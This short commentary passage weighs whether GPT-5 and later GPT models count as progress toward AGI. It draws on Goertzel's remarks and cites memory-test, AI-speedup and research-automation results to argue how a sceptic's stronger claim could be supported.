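Goertzel called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" but warned against mistaking improvements from one generation of GPT models to the next for progress toward genuine AGI. He thinks AGI will require fundamentally new ways to connect knowledge to experience, keep learning and combine different mental abilities.

Yet he also expects GPT-5 and its successors to play "important supporting roles" in future AGI systems. If he is right, they are progress toward AGI in the way that better batteries were progress toward electric cars. A sceptic who calls the series a detour has to make the stronger claim that AGI will use little of what OpenAI has built, or that the money spent on GPT models would have produced AGI sooner if spent elsewhere.

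GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If several more generations improved at everything else but stayed at zero there, that would support the stronger claim by suggesting that the approach can't supply one of the main parts of AGI. The evidence would be stronger still if a system with a very different design learned continuously and overtook GPT models with much less computation.

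Even then, GPT models might have helped researchers find the better design sooner. METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes this plausible. But models did poorly on Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, so for now they seem more likely to speed up the search than to find the design themselves.
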